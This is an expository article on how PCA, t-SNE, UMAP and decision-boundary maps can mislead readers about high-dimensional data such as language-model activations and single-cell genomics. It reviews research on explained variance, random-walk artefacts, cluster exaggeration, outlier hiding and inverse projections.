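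The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap also arises partly because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. Frequency matters too, since a feature present in 10% of the training examples got less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network computed both perfectly.

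The bias towards simple features has exceptions. In a ResNet, a common type of image network, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although the network learned colour faster. In some small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one. So high variance isn't a reliable sign that a feature is simple, but the experiments are good evidence that variance is a poor measure of importance.

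Variance is still informative, though. The easy feature does drive one of the network's answers, and because it has more variance, changing that answer takes a larger change to the activations. Lampinen and colleagues point out that ignoring variance altogether would also mislead. A layer that feeds only two outputs must have many directions with no effect on behaviour, and treating all directions equally would make the two that matter harder to identify. Lampinen and colleagues worry instead about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the strong signals because those are the ones they can find. Experiments that alter activations only partly solve this, because researchers usually choose what to alter with tools such as PCA.

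In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, one direction holds about 38% of the variance related to truth, and another holds about 10%. The stronger one separates true from false in plain statements but reverses them when the sentence contains "not". The weaker one works for both. By layer 12 each holds about a third, and in the middle layers the more general direction becomes the stronger one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers mainly register the form of the sentence, and that the model has not yet computed whether it is true. Picking the direction with the most variance at layer 7 would therefore select the less useful one, and the same procedure a few layers later would give a different result.

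### What the percentages mean in language models

Published figures for explained variance range from a few per cent to almost 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers put into the calculation.

The share of variance a plot explains depends partly on the number of points, so a percentage based on a small number of averages means little without a comparison with random points. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examines how models choose among external tools. It averages the activations for each tool and runs PCA on the averages, for example on 15 vectors for 15 tools. Any K points vary in at most K − 1 directions once their average has been subtracted, so 15 vectors can have at most 14 components, however wide the model is. A two-dimensional plot of three vectors always explains 100% of the variance, while a plot of 15 unrelated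 random vectors in 2,560 dimensions would explain roughly 15%. The study therefore compares its results with random points and finds that the real tool vectors need fewer components to reach 90% of the variance.

The components that Lu and colleagues found among their averaged characters explain much less of the variance among individual responses than among those averages. On 18,777 ordinary responses to users, they explained only 19.4% to 33.6%, depending on the model. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses, which the averaging had largely removed.

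A few extreme values can push the percentage of explained variance close to 100%. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first component alone holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is massive activations, unusually large values that appear in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first, and depend little on the text. In Llama-3.1-8B the first component holds 97% of the variance, but leaving out the first token of each text reduces this to 3%. A plot of all the tokens could therefore account for 97% of the variance and show little more than which tokens came first. Leaving out the first token doesn't work for every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B the first component still held 99.7%.

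Delisle and Tan's main subject is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rebuilds each activation vector from a small number of learned directions. Researchers judge these tools by explained variance too. If w is the share of the variance along the first component, then

total share missed = w × (share missed along the first component) + (1 − w) × (share missed elsewhere)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component's share of the variance, w, is about 0.999. The autoencoder rebuilds that component almost exactly and misses 33% of the remaining variance, but the formula multiplies that 33% by about 0.001, so the reported score is 99.96%. Similarly, when the first component dominates a two-dimensional plot, the plot's total explained variance can be high with almost any second axis.

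Rescaling the data is one way to limit this effect. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scales every activation vector to length 1 before running PCA, so that longer vectors don't count for more. Thirty components then explain 40% to 90% of the variance in models with about 5,000 dimensions. The paper presents this as a sign that a low-dimensional space can describe the models. That may be right, but a flat plot can show only two of the thirty components, and at the lower end of the range, 60% of the variance lies outside all thirty.

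At the layers and tokens highlighted in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the first principal component explains 44% to 71% of the variance and the second explains 16% to 30%, which is high for activations. The plotted points appear to follow a curve, but the paper calls its plots "descriptive rather than inferential" because it did no formal test of the clusters and because projecting 2,560 dimensions onto two can distort shapes.

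A component that explains little of the variance can also be worth plotting. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the first component explains 95.2% of the variance and the second only 2.6%. (The data are susceptibilities, a set of measurements for each token, rather than activations.) The paper still treats the second component as one of the two main axes of its picture, and uses it to compare tokens in a repeated pattern with all the others.

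### Random walks that look like structure

Researchers also use PCA to draw the path a network takes during training. They save its parameters at many steps, treat each saved copy as a point, and plot the points in order. The first two components often explain most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that the same is true of a high-dimensional random walk, which has no structure. High explained variance therefore doesn't show that training takes place near a plane.

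Their starting point is a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

The walk has n independent steps ξₜ with mean zero in d dimensions, where d is much larger than n. PCA can be computed from the dot products between positions alone, and in so many dimensions these are almost the same for every random walk. Two random steps are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the dot product of two positions depends almost entirely on how many steps they have in common. For example, the positions after 300 and 500 steps share the first 300 steps, whichever directions the walk took.

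The n × n table of dot products is therefore fixed in advance, and so are its principal components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that for long walks they are waves in time. The kth component goes through k half-cycles between the start of the walk and the end, and its variance is proportional to

1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n²/(π²k²)

The approximation uses the fact that 1 − cos a is close to a²/2 when a is small. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, dividing by the sum gives the share of the kth component:

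6/(π²k²)

This gives 60.8% for the first component and 15.2% for the second, so a two-dimensional plot captures 76% of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give the total for two components as roughly 80%, which is slightly high, because the formula exceeds 80% only when the third component is included.

The plotted path is just as predictable. At step t, the position along the kth component is proportional to (1/k) · cos(πkt/n). If u is the first coordinate, cos(πt/n), then the second is ½ cos(2πt/n), which equals u² − ½, so the walk appears as a parabola. Plots of other pairs of components give more elaborate Lissajous curves, the shapes traced by two oscillations at right angles. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

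Each step of the walk was nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the walk kept getting farther from its start. A viewer who saw only the parabola would naturally but wrongly describe a path that heads in one direction, reaches a turning point and swings back.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared these results with real training. They trained a linear model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, for 10,000 steps, and a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters on the larger ImageNet collection for 150,000 steps. The ResNet had too many parameters for direct PCA, so they first projected its parameters randomly onto 30,000 dimensions. By the middle of training, the linear model's variances resembled those of a random walk with a constant pull towards a central point. The ResNet's variances resembled those of a random walk drifting steadily in one direction.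 Its plotted paths looked almost identical to those of the pure random walk, except that they had more variance along the first component, especially at the ends of the path.

A path plot shows an explained variance of 76% and a smooth curve when there is no structure to find, so only a departure from that pattern, such as the ResNet's larger first component, is evidence about the training. This doesn't mean that training is random, and the ResNet did learn to classify 71% of its test images correctly.

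*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) shows how to guard against the artefact. Carroll and colleagues trained 24 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to continue sequences of numbers generated by hidden rules, with a different number of rules for each network. A network can solve this task either by memorising the rules or by a general method that also works for new ones. The team recorded each network's predictions at about 2,200 points during training and ran PCA on all the paths together. The first two components explain 27.5% of the variance. In the plot, the paths of networks trained on an intermediate number of rules bend towards the general method, then turn away and end at the memorising one.

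A random walk would also produce a turn, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They trust the turning points because they also measured the networks' error on sequences from rules outside the training set. In the networks whose curves turn, this error falls and then rises again, as it should if the networks adopt the general method and then abandon it. The error is lowest at the turning points in the plot. Calculating the error doesn't involve PCA, so the artefact can't explain the agreement. Carroll and colleagues also found that the curves change noticeably if the recordings are evenly spaced instead of concentrated early in training, so the plot alone would have been weak evidence.

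### The case for PCA

A reader can work out all these failures because PCA has an explicit objective. From a PCA plot and its percentages, the reader can tell exactly how much the original data vary along each axis and how much variance is missing. Draganov and Dohn argue that this makes PCA's output interpretable in a way that UMAP's is not.

Each axis is also a fixed direction in the original space. Researchers can compute a new input's position along that direction, compare the direction with a known concept, or add it to a model's activations and see what changes. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) recommends PCA for language models on similar grounds, as a first look that helps researchers form hypotheses and provides numbers to test them against. The paper assumes that models represent many features as directions, which is a common but not universal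 finding.

PCA can also shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so two dots that are far apart on the plot are at least that far apart in the original space. A gap between two groups of dots is therefore a real gap in the data, though it doesn't show what the model does with it. The absence of a gap is only weak evidence that the groups overlap in the original space, as the 200-dimensional example shows.

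Draganov and Dohn compared PCA with UMAP on three-dimensional data. They started with points on a flat sheet. In one version they added a line of points sticking out of the sheet, and in another they scattered the points above and below it, with a few extreme outliers. PCA's output changed each time, while UMAP's stayed much the same. They also took a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll and added 10 or 20 points exactly on its surface, which leaves its shape unchanged. PCA's output stayed the same, but UMAP's changed considerably.

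## Clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots

Unlike PCA plots, t-SNE and UMAP plots have no axes that correspond to directions in the original space. Both methods turn the data into a table of similarities between pairs of points, then move dots until the similarities calculated from the dots roughly match the table. Anything missing from the table can't affect the plot, and the table omits much of what readers want to know about clusters.

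### How t-SNE places the dots

For each point xᵢ, t-SNE converts the distances to all the other points into shares that add up to 1. The share that goes to xⱼ is

P(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between the two points and the sum runs over every point except xᵢ. These shares are the input affinities. Suppose three other points lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 9 from xᵢ, and 2σᵢ² = 1. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.0001, so the affinities are 73%, 27% and 0.02%. The last point is only three times as far away as the nearest one but gets almost nothing.

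The width σᵢ controls how quickly affinity falls with distance. Users choose one perplexity for the whole plot, and the program adjusts each σᵢ until 2^H equals it, where H = −Σⱼ P(j|i) log₂ P(j|i) is the entropy of the shares. Perplexity is a rough count of neighbours. A point that divides its affinity equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30, a common setting, and the point in the example has a perplexity of about 1.8. To reach the chosen perplexity, σᵢ must be larger in a sparse region than in a dense one. The affinities therefore record which points are closest to xᵢ, but not how close they are.

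For n points, t-SNE combines the two directions into one figure per pair, Pᵢⱼ = (P(j|i) + P(i|j)) / 2n. It then calculates output affinities from the dots y₁, …, yₙ on the page, using a different curve:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This curve falls much more slowly than the exponential, which lets points at moderate distances spread out on a page that has little room for them, but also widens gaps. If all the widths were equal and the plot matched the affinities exactly, with coinciding points still coinciding, then two points D widths apart in the data would be √(exp(D²/2) − 1) apart on the page. That is 0.8 for D = 1 and 9.4 for D = 3, so tripling the distance in the data from 1 to 3 widths would make the distance in the plot almost twelve times as large.

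An exact match is usually impossible, so t-SNE minimises the mismatch, which it measures by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ multiplies each term of t-SNE's loss, so drawing close neighbours far apart increases the loss a lot. Drawing distant points close together adds almost nothing directly, although it leaves less of the total Q for other pairs.

The program usually starts from a small random scatter and moves each dot a little at a time in the direction that lowers the divergence. Two dots attract each other when Pᵢⱼ is greater than Qᵢⱼ and repel each other when Pᵢⱼ is smaller. The dots settle near a local minimum, an arrangement that no small change improves but that may not be the best one.

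In the early steps, the program multiplies every Pᵢⱼ by a constant α. This technique, called early exaggeration, strengthens the attraction and pulls groups of dots into tight clumps that can still move past one another before the plot fills up. The original version of t-SNE used α = 4 for the first 50 steps, and a widely used later version uses α = 12 for the first 250.

### How UMAP differs

UMAP gives xᵢ a non-zero similarity only to its k nearest neighbours. The similarity to a neighbour xⱼ is

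exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − rᵢ) / σᵢ)

where rᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour always gets a similarity of 1, even if it is very far away. UMAP picks σᵢ so that the k similarities add up to log₂ k, then merges the two directions a and b for each pair into a + b − ab.

UMAP's published objective penalises any difference between these similarities and those in the plot. Pairs with high similarity should attract, and all other pairs should repel with a weight close to 1. Calculating the repulsion between all pairs would be slow, so each time the program pulls two linked dots together, it pushes one of them away from only m randomly chosen dots.

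Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what this shortcut minimises on average. The attraction comes out as intended, but the weight of the repulsion between two points falls from nearly 1 to

(tᵢ + tⱼ) m / 2n

where tᵢ is the total similarity of xᵢ to other points, typically close to log₂ k. With UMAP's usual settings of k = 15 and m = 5, and 10,000 points, this weight is about 0.002, or one five-hundredth of the stated one.

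Damrich and Hamprecht then tested UMAP on data that was already two-dimensional. They sampled 1,000 points from a flat ring, used those points as the starting layout, and asked for a two-dimensional plot. UMAP squeezed the ring's width almost to a line. On UMAP's published objective, where lower is better, the original ring scored about 136,000 and the result about 70,000. Scattering all the points infinitely far apart would have scored about 63,000, so UMAP wasn't minimising that objective.

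Damrich and Hamprecht also inverted the non-zero similarities in a dataset of roundworm cells, so the same pairs of cells were linked, but with the wrong strengths. The plot looked much the same, or slightly better. They conclude that UMAP reproduces little more than which points are neighbours. In the same dataset, one type of cell varied in two directions in a PCA plot but appeared as a thin line in the UMAP plot.

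This helps to explain why UMAP's plot barely changed when Draganov and Dohn altered a flat sheet, since a list of neighbours doesn't include their distances. It doesn't explain why UMAP's plot of their Swiss roll was so unstable. Draganov and Dohn also tested Isomap, an older method that preserves distances measured along a neighbour graph, and it responded correctly in both cases. Since Isomap also uses a neighbour graph, the instability probably comes from the way UMAP arranges the dots.

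### Well-separated clusters in the data

Researchers have proved that t-SNE finds clusters when the data contain them. In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) analysed the early exaggeration phase under three assumptions. First, any two points in the same cluster must have an affinity of at least 1/(10ns), where n is the number of points in the data and s is the number in the cluster. This is about a tenth of the affinity they would have if each point shared its affinity equally within its cluster. Second, the exaggeration α times the step size h must be in a range around n/10. Third, all the dots must start within a square 0.02 wide.

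Each cluster on the page then shrinks exponentially fast until its diameter is at most

c · h · (αS + 1/n)

where S is a point's total affinity to other clusters and c is a constant, which Linderman and Steinerberger estimate at about 10. With 10,000 points, a step size of 1 and no affinity between clusters, the limit is 0.001, a twentieth of the width of the starting square. If S is large, the formula gives no useful limit. The standard settings of α = 12 and h = 200 meet the second assumption for up to about 20,000 points.

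The theorem doesn't guarantee that two clusters shrink to different places, though Linderman and Steinerberger argue that a random start makes a collision very unlikely. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that the clusters do separate, under a somewhat different definition of well-clustered data. Their result covers samples from several well-separated bell-shaped distributions. According to Li and Mossel's summary, the cluster centres need to be about d^(1/4) apart in d dimensions when every coordinate has variance 1 within each cluster, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

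In 10,000 dimensions, d^(1/4) is only 10. Two points in the same cluster are typically √20,000 ≈ 141.4 apart, and two points in different clusters are about √20,100 ≈ 141.8 apart. The theorem therefore covers clusters that are real, since their points come from two distributions, but barely affect the distances between points.

Both proofs apply to the plot at the end of early exaggeration. They also allow α to grow in proportion to the number of points, but in practice it stays at about 12. Real data may also fail to meet the proofs' conditions. Yang and colleagues reported in 2021 that several well-clustered datasets didn't satisfy the separation condition of Arora and colleagues, and that t-SNE failed to show the clusters in them even after reasonable tuning.

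### The same plot from much weaker clusters

A reader has the plot and wants to know about the data, so the converse matters more: whether clusters in the plot imply clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that they don't imply clusters of any particular strength. The reason is that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the affinities unchanged:

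exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator of P(j|i) and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

In the earlier example, adding 100 to the squared distances 1, 2 and 9 gives 101, 102 and 109. The affinities are still 73%, 27% and 0.02%. But the distances themselves are now 10.05, 10.10 and 10.44, so the farthest point is only 4% farther away than the nearest.

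We can always construct points with these new distances by giving each point its own new dimension, at right angles to all the others, and moving it a distance of √(C/2) along that dimension. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any two points then grows by C/2 + C/2 = C. Multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't change the affinities either, because each σᵢ scales in proportion. So shrinking any dataset and then adding a constant to its squared distances can make its points as close to equidistant as we like, without changing its t-SNE plots at any perplexity.

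Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of clusters by the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. The dataset's score is the average over all points. It is 1 for perfectly tight clusters and 0 when there is no separation. A point with a = 1 and b = 3 has a score of 0.67, and adding 100 to the squared distances lowers it to 0.04. Their main theorem is that any clustered dataset has such "impostors" at every smaller positive score. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1, in which each of two clusters is a single dot, can be the best possible t-SNE plot of data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

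They demonstrated this with data from single-cell genomics, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Their dataset covers 2,638 blood cells, with each cell's measurements reduced to 50 dimensions in preprocessing. The t-SNE plots of the real and impostor data were practically indistinguishable, although the impostor data had far weaker clusters. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both, but in different positions.

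UMAP subtracts the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, so adding a constant to every distance, rather than to every squared distance as in t-SNE, leaves its similarities unchanged.

These results don't contradict Linderman and Steinerberger, who suggest that the number of separate clusters in the plot is a lower bound on the number in the data. They define a cluster by its affinities, and an impostor has the same affinities as the original, so by their definition it is just as clustered.

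Exact impostors may also need many dimensions. A set of n very nearly equidistant points needs about n − 1, so the most extreme impostors of the 2,638 cells can't exist in 50 dimensions. Someone who knows how many dimensions the data have can rule those out. Reducing the data with PCA before t-SNE, as is common, also rules them out because it removes most of the added dimensions. But when Bergam and colleagues tried this with 1,000 points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, they could still produce similar plots from data with very different silhouette scores.

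### The defence from rank order

Adding a constant to the squared distances doesn't change their order, so every point in an impostor dataset keeps the same nearest neighbour, the same second-nearest, and so on. Bergam and colleagues stress this point. A standard method of grouping points into a tree also gave the same structure for the real cells and the impostor. The plot of the impostor is therefore correct if a cluster is just a set of points closer to one another than to the rest.

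Ignoring the constant can even be an advantage. Independent noise with variance v in each of d coordinates adds about 2dv to every squared distance, and t-SNE cancels most of this addition. In one of Bergam and colleagues' experiments, two clusters stayed equally clear in the plot as the number of dimensions rose from 250 to 4,000, even though the distances between points became almost equal. The points came from two distributions, so the plot was more informative here than the silhouette score.

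But a rank order doesn't show how large the differences behind it are. In the example, errors of 1% in the squared distances could reverse the order of 101 and 102, but not of 1 and 2. A t-SNE plot looks the same in both cases. So the defence works for a claim about which points are nearest to each other in this dataset, but not for a claim that the groups are far apart or would survive a small change in the measurements.

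### Small changes and single points

Bergam and colleagues also proved that nearly identical data can give completely different plots. If t-SNE can produce a plot from some dataset of n points, it can produce the same plot from n points that are almost exactly equidistant. They took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and obtained very different plots. They chose these changes deliberately, so the result does not show that such instability is common. The instability matters because many high-dimensional datasets are close to equidistant.

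Adding a single point can make clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them clearly. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared. The centre of the data is much emptier in 2,000 dimensions than in two. If each coordinate has variance 1 and the clusters' centres are close together, the points are about 63 apart but only about 45 from the average. The new point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others and accounts for a large part of their affinity. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. The PCA plot hardly changed, and UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, although several could still alter its clusters.

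The same attack works on the internal vectors of a language model. Bergam and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points designed to link the topics halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE plot, but adding 1,100 distant outliers didn't weaken the clusters.

t-SNE tolerates outliers because it hides them. An outlier's shares P(j|i) add up to 1, like any other point's, so it keeps at least half the average point's total affinity even if it is a million miles away. If its dot strays too far from the others on the page, the attraction exceeds the repulsion and pulls it back. To make this precise, Bergam and colleagues measure the widest empty strip that separates one dot from all the rest, as a multiple of the diameter of the rest (or of 1, if the diameter is smaller).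 They proved that in a large t-SNE plot this number can't exceed about 3.27, whatever the data. In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2.

In a dataset of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA mostly separated the frauds from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them together. UMAP also hides outliers. It tends to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often leaves them at the edge.

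### When the best plot is a single dot

Equidistant points also expose a problem with the quantity that t-SNE minimises, the divergence between input and output affinities. For such points, all the input affinities are equal. If all the dots coincide, the output affinities are equal too, so the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value. With more than three points, no other arrangement in the plane achieves this, so the best plot by t-SNE's objective is a single dot.

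Li and Mossel proved a similar result for random points on a sphere of radius 1, when every point has the same fixed width σ. As the numbers of dimensions and points grow together at a suitable rate, the arrangement with the lowest divergence almost certainly packs all the dots into a disc whose radius shrinks to zero.

The assumption of a fixed width matters because the perplexity setting normally determines the widths, and for nearly equidistant points the program sets narrow ones that magnify tiny differences. In Li and Mossel's experiments with a perplexity of 30, the final plot shrank noticeably only in a test with 100,000 dimensions.

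The theorem seems to conflict with the positive results. Li and Mossel cut a band around the equator out of the sphere, which leaves two separate caps. Their theorem still applies, so the best plot is still a tiny clump. Yet the result of Arora and colleagues suggests that t-SNE should show the caps as two clusters. Li and Mossel offer three explanations, which can overlap:

- The plot may be tiny but still show two clusters when magnified, with the structure inside each cluster lost.
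- The caps may separate during early exaggeration, which is all that the positive theorem covers, and later steps may spoil the picture.
- The program may stop at a local minimum that separates the caps, although the arrangement with the lowest divergence doesn't.

Their experiment mainly supports the idea of a magnified plot. With 1,000 points in 20 dimensions, t-SNE drew the caps as two distinct clusters, and the positions of points within each cluster had no visible relation to their original positions. But the plot changed a great deal after early exaggeration ended, and 20 dimensions may be too few to test a theorem about very large numbers of dimensions. If good plots depend on stopping at a local minimum, a better optimiser could make them worse.

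### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists have argued about these plots more than anyone else, because single-cell genomics relies on them heavily. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that two-dimensional plots are counter-productive even for exploration. They start from the plots' uses, such as checking whether two datasets mix or whether cell types form clusters, and tracing how cells develop. Each use depends on the plot preserving neighbours, the layout of groups, distances, or some combination of these.

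They then compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the original data, using the Jaccard distance. This distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The averages were consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same. For each cell type, they also ranked the other types by distance. The rankings in the plots had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original data.

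One test of whether UMAP preserves distances used more than 2.5 million small groups of roughly equidistant cells in data from mouse embryos. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but the UMAP plot scattered both kinds of group in the same way.

Chari and Pachter next argue that these errors affect conclusions. For example, they merged two datasets of pancreatic cells using two competing methods. Both methods mixed the cells from the two datasets to a similar degree in the original space, but in the UMAP plots one method appeared to mix them well and the other hardly at all. A biologist who used the plots to choose between the methods would have based the choice on an artefact.

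For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter built a neural network that forces any dataset into a chosen outline, and used it to plot cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type at least as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They took this as evidence that the shapes in ordinary plots are equally arbitrary.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion because both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They instead tested whether a cell's neighbours in the plot belong to the same type. In t-SNE and UMAP plots, a cell's ten nearest neighbours predicted its type correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for two-dimensional PCA and the elephant.

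The type labels came from clustering the same data, which might favour methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells whose true types they knew, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

The two sides agree that t-SNE and UMAP lose most of a cell's nearest neighbours. Lause and colleagues found that the plots recovered between 15% and 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, which is no better than Chari and Pachter's figures. They disagree about whether this matters. A wrong neighbour of the same cell type is an error for someone studying that one cell, but not for someone who wants to see the types.

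I think the reply succeeds against the elephant.

The elephant scored below 62% on cell types where t-SNE and UMAP scored above 90%, so their plots aren't arbitrary in the same sense. But Lause and colleagues address only that argument, not the paper's others or its misleading plots of mixed datasets. Their tests also use only data that contain distinct types. The tests show that t-SNE and UMAP find real clusters, as the positive theorems predict, but not how often clusters in a plot are spurious or exaggerated.

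Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. They took this as a sign that distances in the original space are too noisy to be worth preserving, but the same increase is also what Bergam and colleagues mean by exaggeration.

Lause and colleagues accept that the plots distort distances, advise against using them for later calculations, and want researchers to check any finding in the original data. Their remaining disagreement with Chari and Pachter about practice is whether to use the plots for forming hypotheses, which Lause and colleagues endorse and Chari and Pachter oppose. Most biologists still use the plots. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* (2026) describes a workflow of PCA, a neighbour graph, clustering and UMAP as the de facto standard.

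### What to infer from a cluster, a gap, a size or a lone dot

A visible cluster is reasonable evidence that many of its members rank among one another's closer points in the original space, but not that they are much closer to one another than to everything else. If a model's activation vectors for harmful and harmless requests form two islands in a t-SNE plot, vectors from different groups may be three times as far apart as vectors from the same group, or only a fraction of a per cent farther. Even a small difference could control the model's behaviour, as the coordinate with 0.1% of the variance did in the 200-dimensional example, so the plot doesn't settle whether the model uses the difference. A lack of visible clusters is weak evidence that the original data has none, since one added point can hide them.

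The width of a gap between clusters means very little. Once two clusters are far enough apart in the original data that the affinities between them are practically zero, doubling the distance has practically no effect on the t-SNE plot. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (2024) notes repeated warnings against inferring distances between clusters from t-SNE or UMAP.

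A plot may also show a gap where the data is continuous. When Li and Mossel ran t-SNE on 1,000 points from a circle, the plot showed an open curve with two ends. Linderman and Steinerberger found that t-SNE with default settings could tangle even a straight line, because the random starting positions put parts of the line in the wrong order and the dots couldn't move past one another afterwards.

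The size of a cluster in the plot doesn't show how spread out its points are in the original data. If a cluster has many more points than the perplexity and lies far from everything else, it can become ten times as wide without changing the t-SNE plot, as long as it stays far away. t-SNE makes each σᵢ in the cluster ten times as large, so the affinities stay the same. UMAP can even reverse the relative sizes of clusters. Damrich and Hamprecht cite earlier work in which it spread out dense regions and contracted sparse ones.

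A lone dot is worth investigating, but its distance from the other dots doesn't measure how unusual the point is. The dot may have got stuck during optimization before it reached a cluster. A lack of lone dots isn't evidence that the data have no outliers, because both methods pull outliers towards other points. A better way to find unusual inputs to a model is to calculate each point's distance to its nearest neighbours in the original space.

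## Maps and slices of decision boundaries and loss surfaces

Unlike a t-SNE plot, which shows one dot per activation vector and leaves the rest of the page blank, a picture of a decision boundary or a loss surface has a colour or a height at every pixel, so a viewer cannot tell from the picture that most of the original space is missing. The picture shows the predicted class or the loss only on a two-dimensional sheet through that space, and how informative it is depends on where the sheet lies.

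### How to make a decision map

A decision map is an image coloured by the class that a model predicts at each pixel. A classifier of 28 by 28 photographs needs 784 numbers as input, and a pixel has only two coordinates. The mapmaker therefore needs an inverse projection, a rule that assigns a point of the original space to every position in the plot, including the empty ones. The recipe has four steps:

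1. Project a dataset to two dimensions with a method P, such as UMAP.
2. Fit an inverse projection P⁻¹ that sends each dot back as close as possible to the data point it came from.
3. Lay a grid of pixels over the plot and apply P⁻¹ to each pixel, which gives one artificial input per pixel.
4. Run the classifier f on every artificial input and colour the pixel by the predicted class.

The colour of pixel p is therefore f(P⁻¹(p)). A boundary appears wherever neighbouring pixels have different colours.

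The second step, the inverse projection, usually has no right answer. When a hollow sphere is flattened to a disc, two points land on each interior position, and the inverse projection can return only one of them. At an empty position, there is no data point to compare the result with, so nobody can measure the error.

The three best-known methods differ in how they carry out the first two steps. DBM (decision boundary map) projects the data with UMAP or t-SNE, then trains a separate neural network to turn positions back into inputs. SDBM (supervised decision boundary map) trains one network for both directions, which gives smoother maps but doesn't let the user choose the projection. DeepView changes UMAP so that the classifier's predictions influence which points count as close, and inverts the projection with another modified version of UMAP. Unlike in DBM and SDBM, the artificial inputs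 in DeepView depend on the classifier as well as the data, so two classifiers trained on the same data get maps of different parts of the space.

### The surface behind the map

Wang and Telea investigated which part of the original space these maps show in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (2024). They started with a problem small enough to see in full. They kept three measurements and two species (100 flowers) from Iris, a standard dataset of flower measurements. They trained six classifiers on this data: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

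When the data has three measurements, the original space is a three-dimensional box. Wang and Telea divided it into 150 × 150 × 150 cells, about 3.4 million, and recorded each classifier's prediction in every cell. They then plotted the artificial inputs from each decision map in the same box.

In every case the artificial inputs formed a surface that ran through or near the flowers. DBM and SDBM gave smooth surfaces that passed some distance from many of the flowers, while DeepView gave a rougher one that stayed close to them. The real decision boundary was also a surface, and the line on the decision map was the curve where the two surfaces crossed. The map contained no information about the rest of the boundary.

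The decision tree assigned two separate regions of the box to one of the species. The DBM map showed two separate regions, but the SDBM and DeepView maps did not. A viewer with only the SDBM or DeepView map would have had no reason to suspect that the species had a second region.

The maps did get some broad features right. The real boundaries of the logistic regression, the support vector machine and the neural network were smoother than those of the other three classifiers, and Wang and Telea could see this difference in the maps too.

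Nobody can draw the surface when the data has many dimensions, so Wang and Telea estimated its intrinsic dimension instead. For each artificial input, they took the 120 nearest other artificial inputs and counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. They used synthetic clusters in 10, 30 and 100 dimensions, smartphone motion-sensor data in 561 dimensions, and MNIST handwritten digits in 784 dimensions.

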